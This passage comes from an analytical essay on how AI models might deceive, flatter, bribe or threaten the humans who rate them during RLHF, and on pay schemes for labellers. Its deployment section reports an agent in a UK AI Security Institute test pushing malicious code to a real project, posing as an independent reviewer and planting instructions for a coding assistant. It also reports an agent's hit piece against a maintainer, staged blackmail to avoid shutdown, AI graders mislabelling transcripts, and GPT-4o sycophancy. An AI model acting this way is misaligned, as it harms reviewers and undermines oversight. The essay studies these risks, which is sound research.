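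A bonus probably gives limited protection from deception, since labellers who have been fooled believe they are rating honestly. It can help only if they have some way to check and the extra money makes checking worthwhile. The quiz takers had no way to check. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run tests, but they still wrongly approved answers more often after RLHF.

Against a bribe, the same bonus works better, because it adds to what a dishonest labeller stands to lose.

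The quiz takers did learn to distrust the AI. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than others followed a human adviser, but the gap shrank by about a point per question. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, compliance fell by about 1.6 points per question. When it argued for the right one, compliance fell by less than half a point per question, which could have been chance. After people had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they complied with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human advisers, such an experience made almost no difference.

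This is encouraging for labelling, where one person might read hundreds of answers from the same model. But the learning depended on catching the AI in a falsehood, and a labeller who never knows enough to spot one would have no reason to become suspicious. The analysis was also exploratory, because the researchers looked for the pattern after noticing the decline.

In experiments on debate, the judge also sees an opponent's arguments. The results depend a good deal on the set-up. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people answer hard questions about a text, and gave some of them written arguments for both a right and a wrong answer. The arguments did not help people answer the questions.

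Michael and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges couldn't read the text, but the human debaters could read it and reveal short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without any arguments.

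An opponent gives the judge a specific reason to doubt the false claim, which a bonus can't do. Ordinary RLHF comparisons show two answers side by side, but neither is written in response to the other, so a false citation in one goes unchallenged unless the labeller already knows it is false.

### Debaters, canvassers and charity

By 2026, AI systems were better than expert humans at changing people's opinions in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes.

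| Persuader | Pay | Points gained over a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers | £12 an hour, and £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, and about £8 per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, and about £8.50 per conversation | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |

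People in every group except the ordinary crowd workers also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Some of them later practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this didn't lead to a statistically significant improvement in their results.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write replies of about 55 words and take a minute and a half over each. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did.

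Claude's success in the quiz experiment seemed to have a different explanation. Liu, Salvi and colleagues linked it to words of total conviction, such as "absolutely" and "completely", but Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI systems used such words less than people did. The tasks may account for some of the disagreement, because a short chat about a trivia question leaves little room for 37 claims. Both explanations rest on statistical associations, so neither firmly establishes why people were persuaded.

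These results don't carry over directly to labelling. An opinion about a policy has no correct answer to check it against, while a labeller often has guidelines to follow and someone checking the work. The AI was also arguing about the policy and had nothing to gain from a good rating of its own replies. When both answers in a comparison come from AI models, the AI's advantage over a human debater matters much less than whether one kind of AI answer has an advantage over another.

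The experiment with the slowed-down AI partly tests that. People rated their partner after each conversation, which is much closer to a labeller's task than rating a policy. When the AI was restricted, its ratings fell by about 12 points out of 100 for the strength of its arguments, about 12 for how much people had learned, and about 7 for how understood they felt. So the AI earned better ratings when it could write more and faster, but the experiment changed length and speed together and can't show how much each contributed.

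People were poor at noticing when those extra claims were false. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people what a system did to them is an unreliable way to detect covert influence, because they may be mistaken or agree simply because of the question. Here the mistaken impressions are the important result, because training on ratings like these would reward a model for making many claims and do little to reward checking them.

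The effects had mostly worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. An initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. The decay matters a lot for an election but hardly matters for RLHF, because a labeller votes within minutes, when the effect is strongest.

In the last experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some spoke to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity, and others spoke to Claude Opus 4.6. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and Claude by about 21p, compared with a chat about something else.

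Here people gave up their own money after an AI talked to them, so the result seems relevant, within limits, to labellers who might lose a bonus. Most people already approve of giving to a children's charity, and the AI only had to make it seem more worthwhile. A labeller who knowingly chooses a bad answer would have to overcome an objection to doing so. The money was also a windfall of at most £1. The result is better evidence that people will act on what an AI tells them, at a small cost, than that they would accept a loss to give it a high rating.

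### Gifts to the person doing the rating

None of the experimenters so far told an AI to offer a judge money or threaten one, so their results don't measure how a rater would respond to either. The nearest evidence on bribes comes from studies of gifts between people.

Youmans and Jee (2007), in *Fudging the Numbers*, studied six university classes that were about to evaluate their course. An experimenter from outside the course offered chocolate to three of the classes before handing out the forms. Those classes gave more positive evaluations than the other three.

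Hessler and colleagues (2018), in *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, ran a larger, randomised version with 118 medical students in 20 groups. Half of the groups had free chocolate cookies during a session on emergency medicine. Those groups rated the teachers about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher. They also rated the course material higher, though it was the same for everyone.

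These studies are small for such a striking conclusion. Students in the same class share a teacher's good day or a noisy room, so six classes provide much less evidence than the number of students suggests. Three classes could easily differ from three others by chance. The cookie study is stronger because it randomly assigned 20 groups, but it covered only one course.

If the effect is real, the chocolate may just have put students in a better mood. It came from an outsider, so they had no favour to return to the teacher. In an RLHF comparison, only the difference between the two answers counts, and a good mood should raise a labeller's opinion of both. Something pleasant in one of the answers could still tip the comparison, since the labeller might credit that answer with the feeling. When a user clicks thumbs-up on a single reply, there is no second answer to cancel out the effect of mood.

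Paying for reviews is closer to a bribe, because the money comes from the person being rated. In the field experiments in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* (2015), Cabral and Li offered eBay buyers a rebate for leaving feedback of any kind. Larger rebates barely increased the number of buyers who left feedback. But when delivery was slow, buyers offered a rebate were less likely to leave negative feedback.

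The rebate didn't depend on what buyers wrote, so a purely self-interested buyer would have had no reason to hold back a complaint. Cabral and Li interpret the result as reciprocity, where people return a kindness even when nobody enforces the deal. Some labellers would likewise feel they owed something for a gift-card code, even though, as noted earlier, they could copy it and then vote for the other answer.

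It is unclear how far this extends to chatbots. The seller had spent money on the buyers, and many people would feel less grateful to software. The buyers could also write what they liked, whereas a labeller's employer pays for an honest opinion. Most importantly, the rebate was a believable offer and the chocolate and cookies were already in the room, whereas a chatbot can only promise a gift.

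## What deployed systems and agents have done

Evidence from real deployments is messier than evidence from experiments, because several things usually change at once and the main account often comes from the company whose product misbehaved. Its advantage is that the users and reviewers were not following a researcher's script.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

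The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had developed several changes separately, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and combined them because each looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but their pre-launch checks didn't test for it.

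OpenAI launched the model despite testers' unease because users liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, it said it believed that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

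An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal takes away 0.3 points when an answer agrees with a user's mistake, while the thumbs signal adds 0.5. If the thumbs signal makes up a share w of the total reward, agreeing with the mistake earns

−0.3(1 − w) + 0.5w

At w = 0.2, agreement loses 0.14 points, and with a β of 0.1, ideal training would cut the odds of agreement to about a quarter of their starting value. At w = 0.5, agreement gains 0.10 points, and the same training would multiply the odds by about 2.7. Changing only the weights of the two signals therefore reverses the model's behaviour. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

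The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery. OpenAI says such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, the same clicks reward it in training and then count in the model's favour in the test. The expert testers could disagree with the users because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles and their own sense of how it should behave.

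OpenAI's update is the clearest case of a widely used product becoming more sycophantic after a developer trained it on users' approval. It fits the experiments with simulated users, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, because OpenAI reported no run of the same update without it. OpenAI described its findings as an early assessment. It also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Memory is worth watching because it could supply the user profiles a model would need to target particular users.

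It is also unclear whether OpenAI had used thumbs data as a reward before. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe as understanding that this was the first time, but OpenAI's first statement describes such signals as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Lowe considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret, but it will help less if the model has changed what they want by then, as with the man whom a recommendation system turned into a conspiracy theorist.

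### Leaderboards where visitors vote

Developers can also tune a model to please a particular group of voters. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by its visitors' votes, and a high rank is valuable publicity.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard, which put its Maverick model in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the version the public could download. LMArena published examples of the experimental model's replies, many of them long, chatty and full of emojis, and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The public version later joined the leaderboard in 32nd place.

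The fall from second to 32nd suggests that style can win a lot of votes, but it doesn't show how many, because Meta did not explain every difference between the two versions. Meta also chose to tune the model for these voters, so the case is better evidence of Meta's incentives than of what a model might discover during training.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Developers could test many versions and publish only the best score, which inflates a ranking even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good versions each had a random error of about 10 points in their scores, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. A true 20-point lead would mean winning about 53% of votes, so luck alone could move a model past close rivals. LMArena disputed parts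 of the study.

The same study found that training on data from the site made models better at pleasing its judges. Raising the share of this data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from similar questions. Some of that gain may be real improvement at what visitors ask for, and some may be adaptation to their tastes.

Voters can also cheat. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) correctly identified the model behind a reply more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation, an attacker who could do this needed roughly a thousand votes to change the rankings. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) needed only hundreds. Their attacker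 also voted in contests that didn't include the favoured model, since a rival's win or loss can affect the favoured model's rank.

Neither group attacked the live site, so the results show how vulnerable the method is, not how often people rig it. The votes can matter beyond the leaderboard because researchers, including Wen and colleagues, also train reward models on them.

### A false second opinion

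Recent AI agents can open accounts, send messages and publish web pages, which gives them ways to pressure a human reviewer that a chatbot lacks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked several agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. It let them use the internet and switched off filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run.

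The most serious case began when Mythos 5 failed to get the data from inside the network. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), the agent then noticed that one of the test machines contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It searched GitHub for the project it believed the machine was downloading. It picked a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test and submitted a change that contained malicious code. The project's maintainer would have had to approve the change.

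A student spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainer. The agent altered the code to make it look harmless, claimed to have left the suspicious part in by accident, and kept asking the maintainer to accept the change. It then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as a user of the software who had independently reviewed the change and found it helpful.

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the student later told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI agent and had begun to doubt his conclusion after both accounts replied. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed he was right. The maintainer rejected the change.

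The second account is a good example of deception because its message was persuasive only if it seemed to come from someone else. The student overcame the deception by running a test whose result didn't depend on how many people seemed to disagree with him. He had an advantage over the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study because he already suspected a specific kind of harm and knew what to look for.

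The agent also tried to redirect the developer's AI coding assistant by hiding instructions in a report on another of his projects. An AI grader that reads an agent's work could face the same kind of attack, because an AI model may treat text it reads as a command. A human reviewer would have no reason to follow such instructions.

The set-up encouraged some of this behaviour. In several runs, AISI had mistakenly worded the task so that it seemed impossible without going beyond the rules. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people. But in some other runs, the agent acted this way even with the correct instructions for the task.

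AISI could not initially say whether the agent had known that its targets were real. In a follow-up published on 23 October 2026, AISI researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions, edited to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that this did not reduce the rate of attack. When asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model often agreed that it would, then went ahead. When it misjudged whether a target was real, it always mistook a real target for a simulated one. An honest misunderstanding would be more likely to produce some mistakes in each direction.

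Anthropic ran its own replays from a fixed point in the original run. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Each replay started partway through a run in which Mythos 5 went on to begin the attack, so the 83% doesn't estimate how often it would do so from a fresh start. But the comparison does suggest that models can differ a lot in the same situation.

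The agent sought the maintainer's approval to get its code onto a machine and retrieve the data, not to raise a rating. AISI was measuring the model's abilities, not training it on the maintainer's decisions. The maintainer was also protecting his own project, and a stranger could warn him in the public discussion. A paid labeller who works alone has less reason to investigate and less chance of outside help.

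### A public attack after a rejection

In February 2026, an agent tried to shame a reviewer, rather than trick one as in the AISI case. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him as saying that the project was struggling with a surge of poor AI-generated contributions, so it required a human who could explain any new code. When an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement, Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

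The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model broad permission to act for its owner. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he described the agent's post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

The basic facts are well supported. On 12 February, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described the code request, its closure and the link to the blog post. The agent's owner came forward anonymously a few days later. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" and had switched between several AI models, which makes it hard to attribute the attack to any one model.

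Nobody has independently established how much the owner contributed. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) lists the case under a headline in which the agent "allegedly" published the post. A commenter on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that no one who hasn't seen the agent's instructions can know whether it acted autonomously. The owner could have told it to be combative, or written part of the post.

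The attack didn't succeed, and the agent soon backed down. According to the Longterm Wiki, it published another complaint about "gatekeeping" and then a post about a truce, and apologised to Shambaugh for an "inappropriate and personal" response.

Strictly speaking, the blog post was a punishment, because it came after Shambaugh's decision and set no condition. It could still work as a threat if he thought reversing the decision would end the attack, or if other maintainers feared they would be next. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) interpret it as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind.

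The case weakens one argument for why models don't threaten labellers. Wentworth's Doomimir said that labellers know a model is unlikely to hurt them. That is a reasonable belief about a chatbot that can only reply on a rating page, but less so about an agent that can find a reviewer's name, search for past writing and publish an accusation. Such an agent raises the chance that the reviewer suffers the harm after refusing, which is q in the earlier inequality.

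Most labellers are safer from this than Shambaugh was, because the model they rate doesn't normally have access to their identities. His name and decision were public. A company employee who reviews an agent's work and shares an email system with it is more exposed, much like the bribed employee in Cotra's scenario.

### Staged blackmail

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic had already tested whether models would threaten someone in that position. Researchers placed models in a fictional company and gave them control of its email. In one scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs, and leading models from several other companies did so in most of theirs.

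This result shows that a model can make a credible threat without researchers telling it to and without training that rewards blackmail. It also qualifies the argument that threats are too rare for training to reinforce, since the model made one in 96% of runs. But a question about antibiotics gives the model no embarrassing secret and no reason to use one, so this rate can't replace the missing figure for how often threats appear in ordinary labelling.

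The researchers had also built the scenario to leave few other ways of preventing the shutdown. In another version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, but only 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test. Tests may therefore understate the danger, but the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so the runs may have differed in other ways. A model that had already decided on blackmail might also have been less likely to mention a test.

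Lynch and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. This is encouraging, but a good result on a well-known test is less informative than one on an unfamiliar test. In their newer simulations, Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and often tailored the details to the models they were testing, so they warn against treating the failure rates as estimates for ordinary use or as a ranking of models.

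In the blackmail scenario, the model threatened an executive to avoid being shut down. The executive was not rating the model's work, and his giving in would not have affected any reward. The staged tests measured only how models behaved after training. To find out whether RLHF teaches models to threaten raters, researchers would have to let the threatened person's rating affect training and see whether threats became more common.

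One of the 2026 simulations concerns ratings, but with the AI as the rater. Lynch and colleagues report that models asked to label transcripts sometimes mislabelled them to influence what would happen next. An AI grader that did this would corrupt the reward even if the model being graded hadn't tried to influence the grader. An employer can't fix this by hiding the grader's identity or banning gifts, because the bias comes from the grader's own stake in the result.

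## Models and tests of how labellers are paid

Human labellers also have a financial stake in how they rate, even if they don't care how the model turns out. Suppose a company pays 50 cents per comparison. A labeller who spends three minutes reading both answers earns $10 an hour, while one who skims them for 30 seconds earns $60. Any flat fee per task rewards speed like this, and the company receives the same kind of click from both labellers.

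Paying labellers is what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal (the company) hires an agent (the labeller) whose effort it can't see, so it has to tie pay to something it can see. Many employers judge the finished work instead. *How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, explains why that is hard with preference ratings. People can reasonably prefer different answers, so an unusual vote isn't necessarily a careless one. The company also mixes each labeller's votes with everyone else's before training, so it can't trace a fault in the model back to one person.

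In Liu and colleagues' coin-flip model, described earlier, the labeller chooses η, the share of comparisons to read carefully, by weighing the effort against the extra pay. The company weighs the value of better ratings against the wage, and has to offer enough to keep the labeller from leaving. If the company could see η, it could pay for the level of care it wanted. Liu and colleagues compare real payment schemes with that ideal.

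### Checking votes that have no right answer

The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons and count how often the two agree. For a given pair of answers, the chance of agreement is

P(agree) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(e − ½)

where p is the probability that a careful labeller picks the first answer and e is the probability that the expert does. If both are 95%, a fully careful labeller agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%. If both are 60%, the careful labeller's figure falls to 52%. On pairs that close, the company would need nearly 7,000 checks to tell the two labellers apart with a 5% chance of error either way.

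Real comparisons include both clear and close cases. Liu and colleagues calculated how well the best possible test could do on four preference datasets. On three of them, it needed 100 to 500 checks per labeller to reduce errors to a reasonable level. If a labeller produces 1,000 ratings a week, a company that can afford that many checks could hire the expert to do the labelling instead, but the expert's work would also need checking.

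They propose showing labellers some pairs twice and counting how often they repeat their first choice:

P(same choice) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

The term δ allows for careful people who change their minds. With δ = 0.02, a labeller who reads every pair carefully makes the same choice on a repeated pair 99% of the time, and one who reads 80% of pairs carefully does so 89% of the time. Over 50 repeated pairs, the first would contradict themselves about 0.5 times on average and the second more than five times. The check works equally well when the public is evenly divided, because it compares each labeller's choices only with their own earlier ones.

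This advantage depends on careless labellers answering at random. A labeller who always picks the longer answer, or who remembers their last choice and repeats it, is careless but consistent. One who falls for flattery will probably fall for it both times. The check therefore catches random errors but misses systematic ones, which averaging doesn't remove.

### What a bonus can buy

A company that can check labellers' work can pay a single bonus to every labeller who passes a threshold, which Liu and colleagues call a binary contract, or pay a little more for each comparison that passes, which they call a linear contract.

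Under both, pay depends partly on luck, since a careful labeller can disagree with the expert or slip on a repeated pair. The model assumes that labellers dislike risk, so the company must either pay them extra for bearing it or accept less careful work. This leaves the company short of the ideal by an amount that shrinks as the number of checks, n, grows:

| Contract | Shortfall from the ideal | Shortfall left after going from 100 to 400 checks |
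|---|---|---|
| Linear | Θ(1/n) | 25% |
| Binary | Θ(1/√(n log n)) | about 44% |

Θ means that, for large n, the shortfall is within constant factors of the expression in brackets. No contract can have a better rate than the linear one.

If labellers didn't mind risk, only their average pay would matter, and in theory one check would be enough. But the pay at stake on that check could be very large, because a weak check needs a large reward to have an effect. On pairs where the labeller and the expert each have a 60% chance of choosing the same one of the two answers, pay would have to be about 25 times as sensitive to agreement with an expert as to agreement on repeated pairs.

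These results come from proofs and simulations that assume labellers understand the contract and maximise their own benefit. That is a strong assumption about people comparing responses at home.

### Golden questions

A golden question is one whose right answer the company already knows. The company mixes golden questions in with ordinary comparisons so that labellers can't tell which answers will be checked. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed a bonus for labellers whose level of care, as estimated from these questions, passes a threshold.

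They found the same slow rate, Θ(1/√(n log n)), for a much wider range of tests. The rate is slow because labellers adjust their effort to the test. If a labeller's effort stayed fixed at a level above the threshold, their chance of failing through bad luck would fall exponentially as the company added golden questions. But as the test gets more accurate, a labeller can ease off a little, leaving a smaller margin above the threshold, and still be almost certain to pass.

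The table shows a simple case in which a labeller's score on each golden question varies around their true level with a standard deviation of one point, and raising that level by one point takes effort equal in value to the bonus.

| Golden questions | Chance of failing if effort stays fixed | Chance of failing if the labeller adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 400 | 0.04% | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.3% |

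Extra questions still help, but some labellers who work exactly as hard as the company intended will lose the bonus by chance. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) raises a related concern that paying for effort can be unfair to people who have little time, few resources or less familiarity with the task. But a threshold gives the company clearer control than linear pay does over how much effort labellers choose.

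Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using from a few tens to a hundred golden questions. These should have almost certain answers, so that labellers don't lose the bonus over an honest difference of opinion, and should look like the other questions, so that labellers can't save their effort for the golden ones. To find candidates, the researchers selected the pairs for which a reward model's predictions were most certain. On most of the six datasets they used, more than 90% of the predictions for the most certain tenth of pairs matched the recorded preferences. They suggest having human experts screen the candidates afterwards.

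Questions chosen this way mainly test attention, because a question with an obvious answer can't show whether a labeller would catch a convincing falsehood. The method also risks circularity, since a reward model trained on the ratings of deceived labellers may be confident about the wrong answer. Without a good expert screen, a labeller who answered correctly would then lose the bonus.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons, two of which were checks. Those who got both checks right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the checks were golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which response to select, as in survey attention checks.

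| Type of check | Accuracy on the other questions, passed both checks | Accuracy on the other questions, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions were only slightly better at separating the more accurate labellers from the less accurate ones. There were seven other questions, so each mistake lowered a person's accuracy by 14 points. The four-point difference between the gaps is less than a third of a question per person, which chance could easily produce in groups this small. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, since everyone had the chance to earn one.

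Another drawback of the instructed checks is that labellers who meet many of them learn to follow instructions in the material they are rating, even against the rating guidelines. The researchers added the instruction to the text of the prompt and chose the required response at random, so obeying could mean selecting the less safe one. The fake attention check in Cotra's scenario would exploit this habit of obeying, which golden questions don't teach.

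Chatbot users are harder to check, because they haven't agreed to take a test. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing them answers from two models, one of them known to be better overall, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model. This method needs no prepared answers, but it could give less weight to a user who notices when the better model is wrong.

### Paying labellers to agree

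When a company has no right answers to check labels against, it can compare labellers with one another. The simplest scheme pays a fee to everyone who votes with the majority. It relies on honest labellers usually agreeing, so that each expects to earn the fee by being honest.

Suppose answer A relies on an invented clinical trial, and answer B is correct. A labeller notices that the trial is invented but thinks there is a 70% chance that most of the other labellers will miss it. The fee is $1.

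| Vote | Pay if most choose A (70%) | Pay if most choose B (30%) | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $0 | $0.70 |
| B | $0 | $1 | $0.30 |

Voting honestly costs this labeller 40 cents on average. The scheme pays labellers for predicting the other votes, and a labeller's own opinion matters only as a clue to how the others will vote. It also pays everyone in full if they all click the answer on the left without reading.

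Researchers have designed better schemes, called peer prediction, that pay people according to how their reports relate to other people's, so that honest reports earn the most. In an early example, the Bayesian truth serum, each person gives their own answer and predicts what others will say. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a scheme for comparisons that needs only one ordinary vote from each labeller.

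It uses three answers, A, B and C. One labeller compares A with B, a second compares B with C, and a third compares A with C. The first labeller's pay depends on where the other two votes place C:

| The other two votes | Pay for choosing A over B | Pay for choosing B over A |
|---|---|---|
| A beats C, and C beats B | +2 | −2 |
| B beats C, and C beats A | −2 | +2 |
| C beats both or loses to both | 0 | 0 |

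If the first labeller honestly prefers A to B, that is some evidence that other people would too, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Suppose the labeller expects C to beat B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time. Choosing A then earns 0.4 units on average, and choosing B loses 0.4. The company could add 2 units to every payment so that no labeller owes it money.

If everyone votes at random or always clicks the left-hand answer, the average payment is zero before any such addition. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is each labeller's best choice when the others are honest. They also prove that if all labellers use the same strategy, honesty pays the most, tied only with reporting the opposite of what they think.

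This solves the problem of labellers who agree without reading, but not fully that of the invented trial. The proof assumes that labellers are similar enough that one person's judgement is a good guide to another's. If most of them believe the trial is real, A will tend to beat C, and a labeller who knows it was invented will still earn more by choosing A. Chen and colleagues describe a similar failure with phones, where someone who likes new technology might misreport if their pay depended on two people who prefer older, more stable models.

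Their test used existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They selected 249 women of similar age and background, because the scheme assumes that labellers are similar, and calculated what it would have paid them. More than 75% would have earned a positive amount for their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The scheme also favoured honest answers in further tests with less similar people. Nobody in the test was working for this pay, so it shows that the formula rewards real preferences but doesn't show whether labellers would respond to it.

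Labellers can also agree without reading the answers if they copy the same chatbot's choice. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts peer prediction to detect this cheating. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to the models themselves, scoring each answer by how much it helps an expert model predict another model's answer. Honest answers should score higher, though presumably by less when the models share a mistake.

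### A bribe that costs nothing

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a further weakness of majority pay that matters for bribery. The voters in its setting are users of a cryptocurrency system rather than labellers. They vote on whether a statement is true, and those in the majority earn a reward. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, credits the attack to Andrew Miller.

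Let P be the normal reward and ε (epsilon) a small extra amount. The briber promises P + ε to everyone who votes for A, but only if A loses. With a reward of $1 and an extra 10 cents, the payoffs are:

| Vote | If most choose B | If most choose A |
|---|---|---|
| B | $1 | $0 |
| A | $1.10 | $1 |

Voting for A pays more whatever the others do, so everyone votes for A. A wins, the briber owes nothing, and the system pays the voters their usual $1.

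An ordinary bribe has to exceed what the labeller expects to lose by being dishonest, as in the earlier inequality. When labellers are paid for agreeing with the majority, a labeller who expects the others to accept the bribe loses money by refusing it. If most of them do accept, a company that looks for cheats by checking who disagrees with the majority would single out the honest labeller.

When DanielVarga (2015) shared the attack on the forum LessWrong in *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, a commenter questioned whether voting for A is always the best choice. The table omits one case because it treats the majority as fixed. If the other votes are evenly split, the remaining voter decides the result and earns $1 either way, so they have no financial reason to prefer A or B. This rarely happens with thousands of voters, but it could happen often with three labellers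 per comparison.

The attack works only if voters know that the system pays the majority, care more about the money than about the truth, and believe the briber's promise. Buterin suggests that the briber could rely on a good reputation, a trusted third party that holds the money, or a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically. The briber also needs enough money to make the promise credible, even if none of it is spent. With 1,001 voters, up to 500 people could vote for A and lose, so the briber would have to show that $550 was available. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), a follow-up post, Buterin likewise describes the attacker as someone willing to commit a large enough sum.

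A single-reply chatbot has no way to pay people according to how they vote. An AI agent with funds, or a person who wants to promote a product, could come closer to meeting the conditions for this attack. A company can make the attack much harder by keeping individual votes private, because a briber who can't see the votes doesn't know whom to pay. It can also pay labellers for their accuracy on golden questions instead of their agreement with the majority. One labeller's pay then doesn't depend on how the others vote, so a briber can't use the company's money to fund the bribes.

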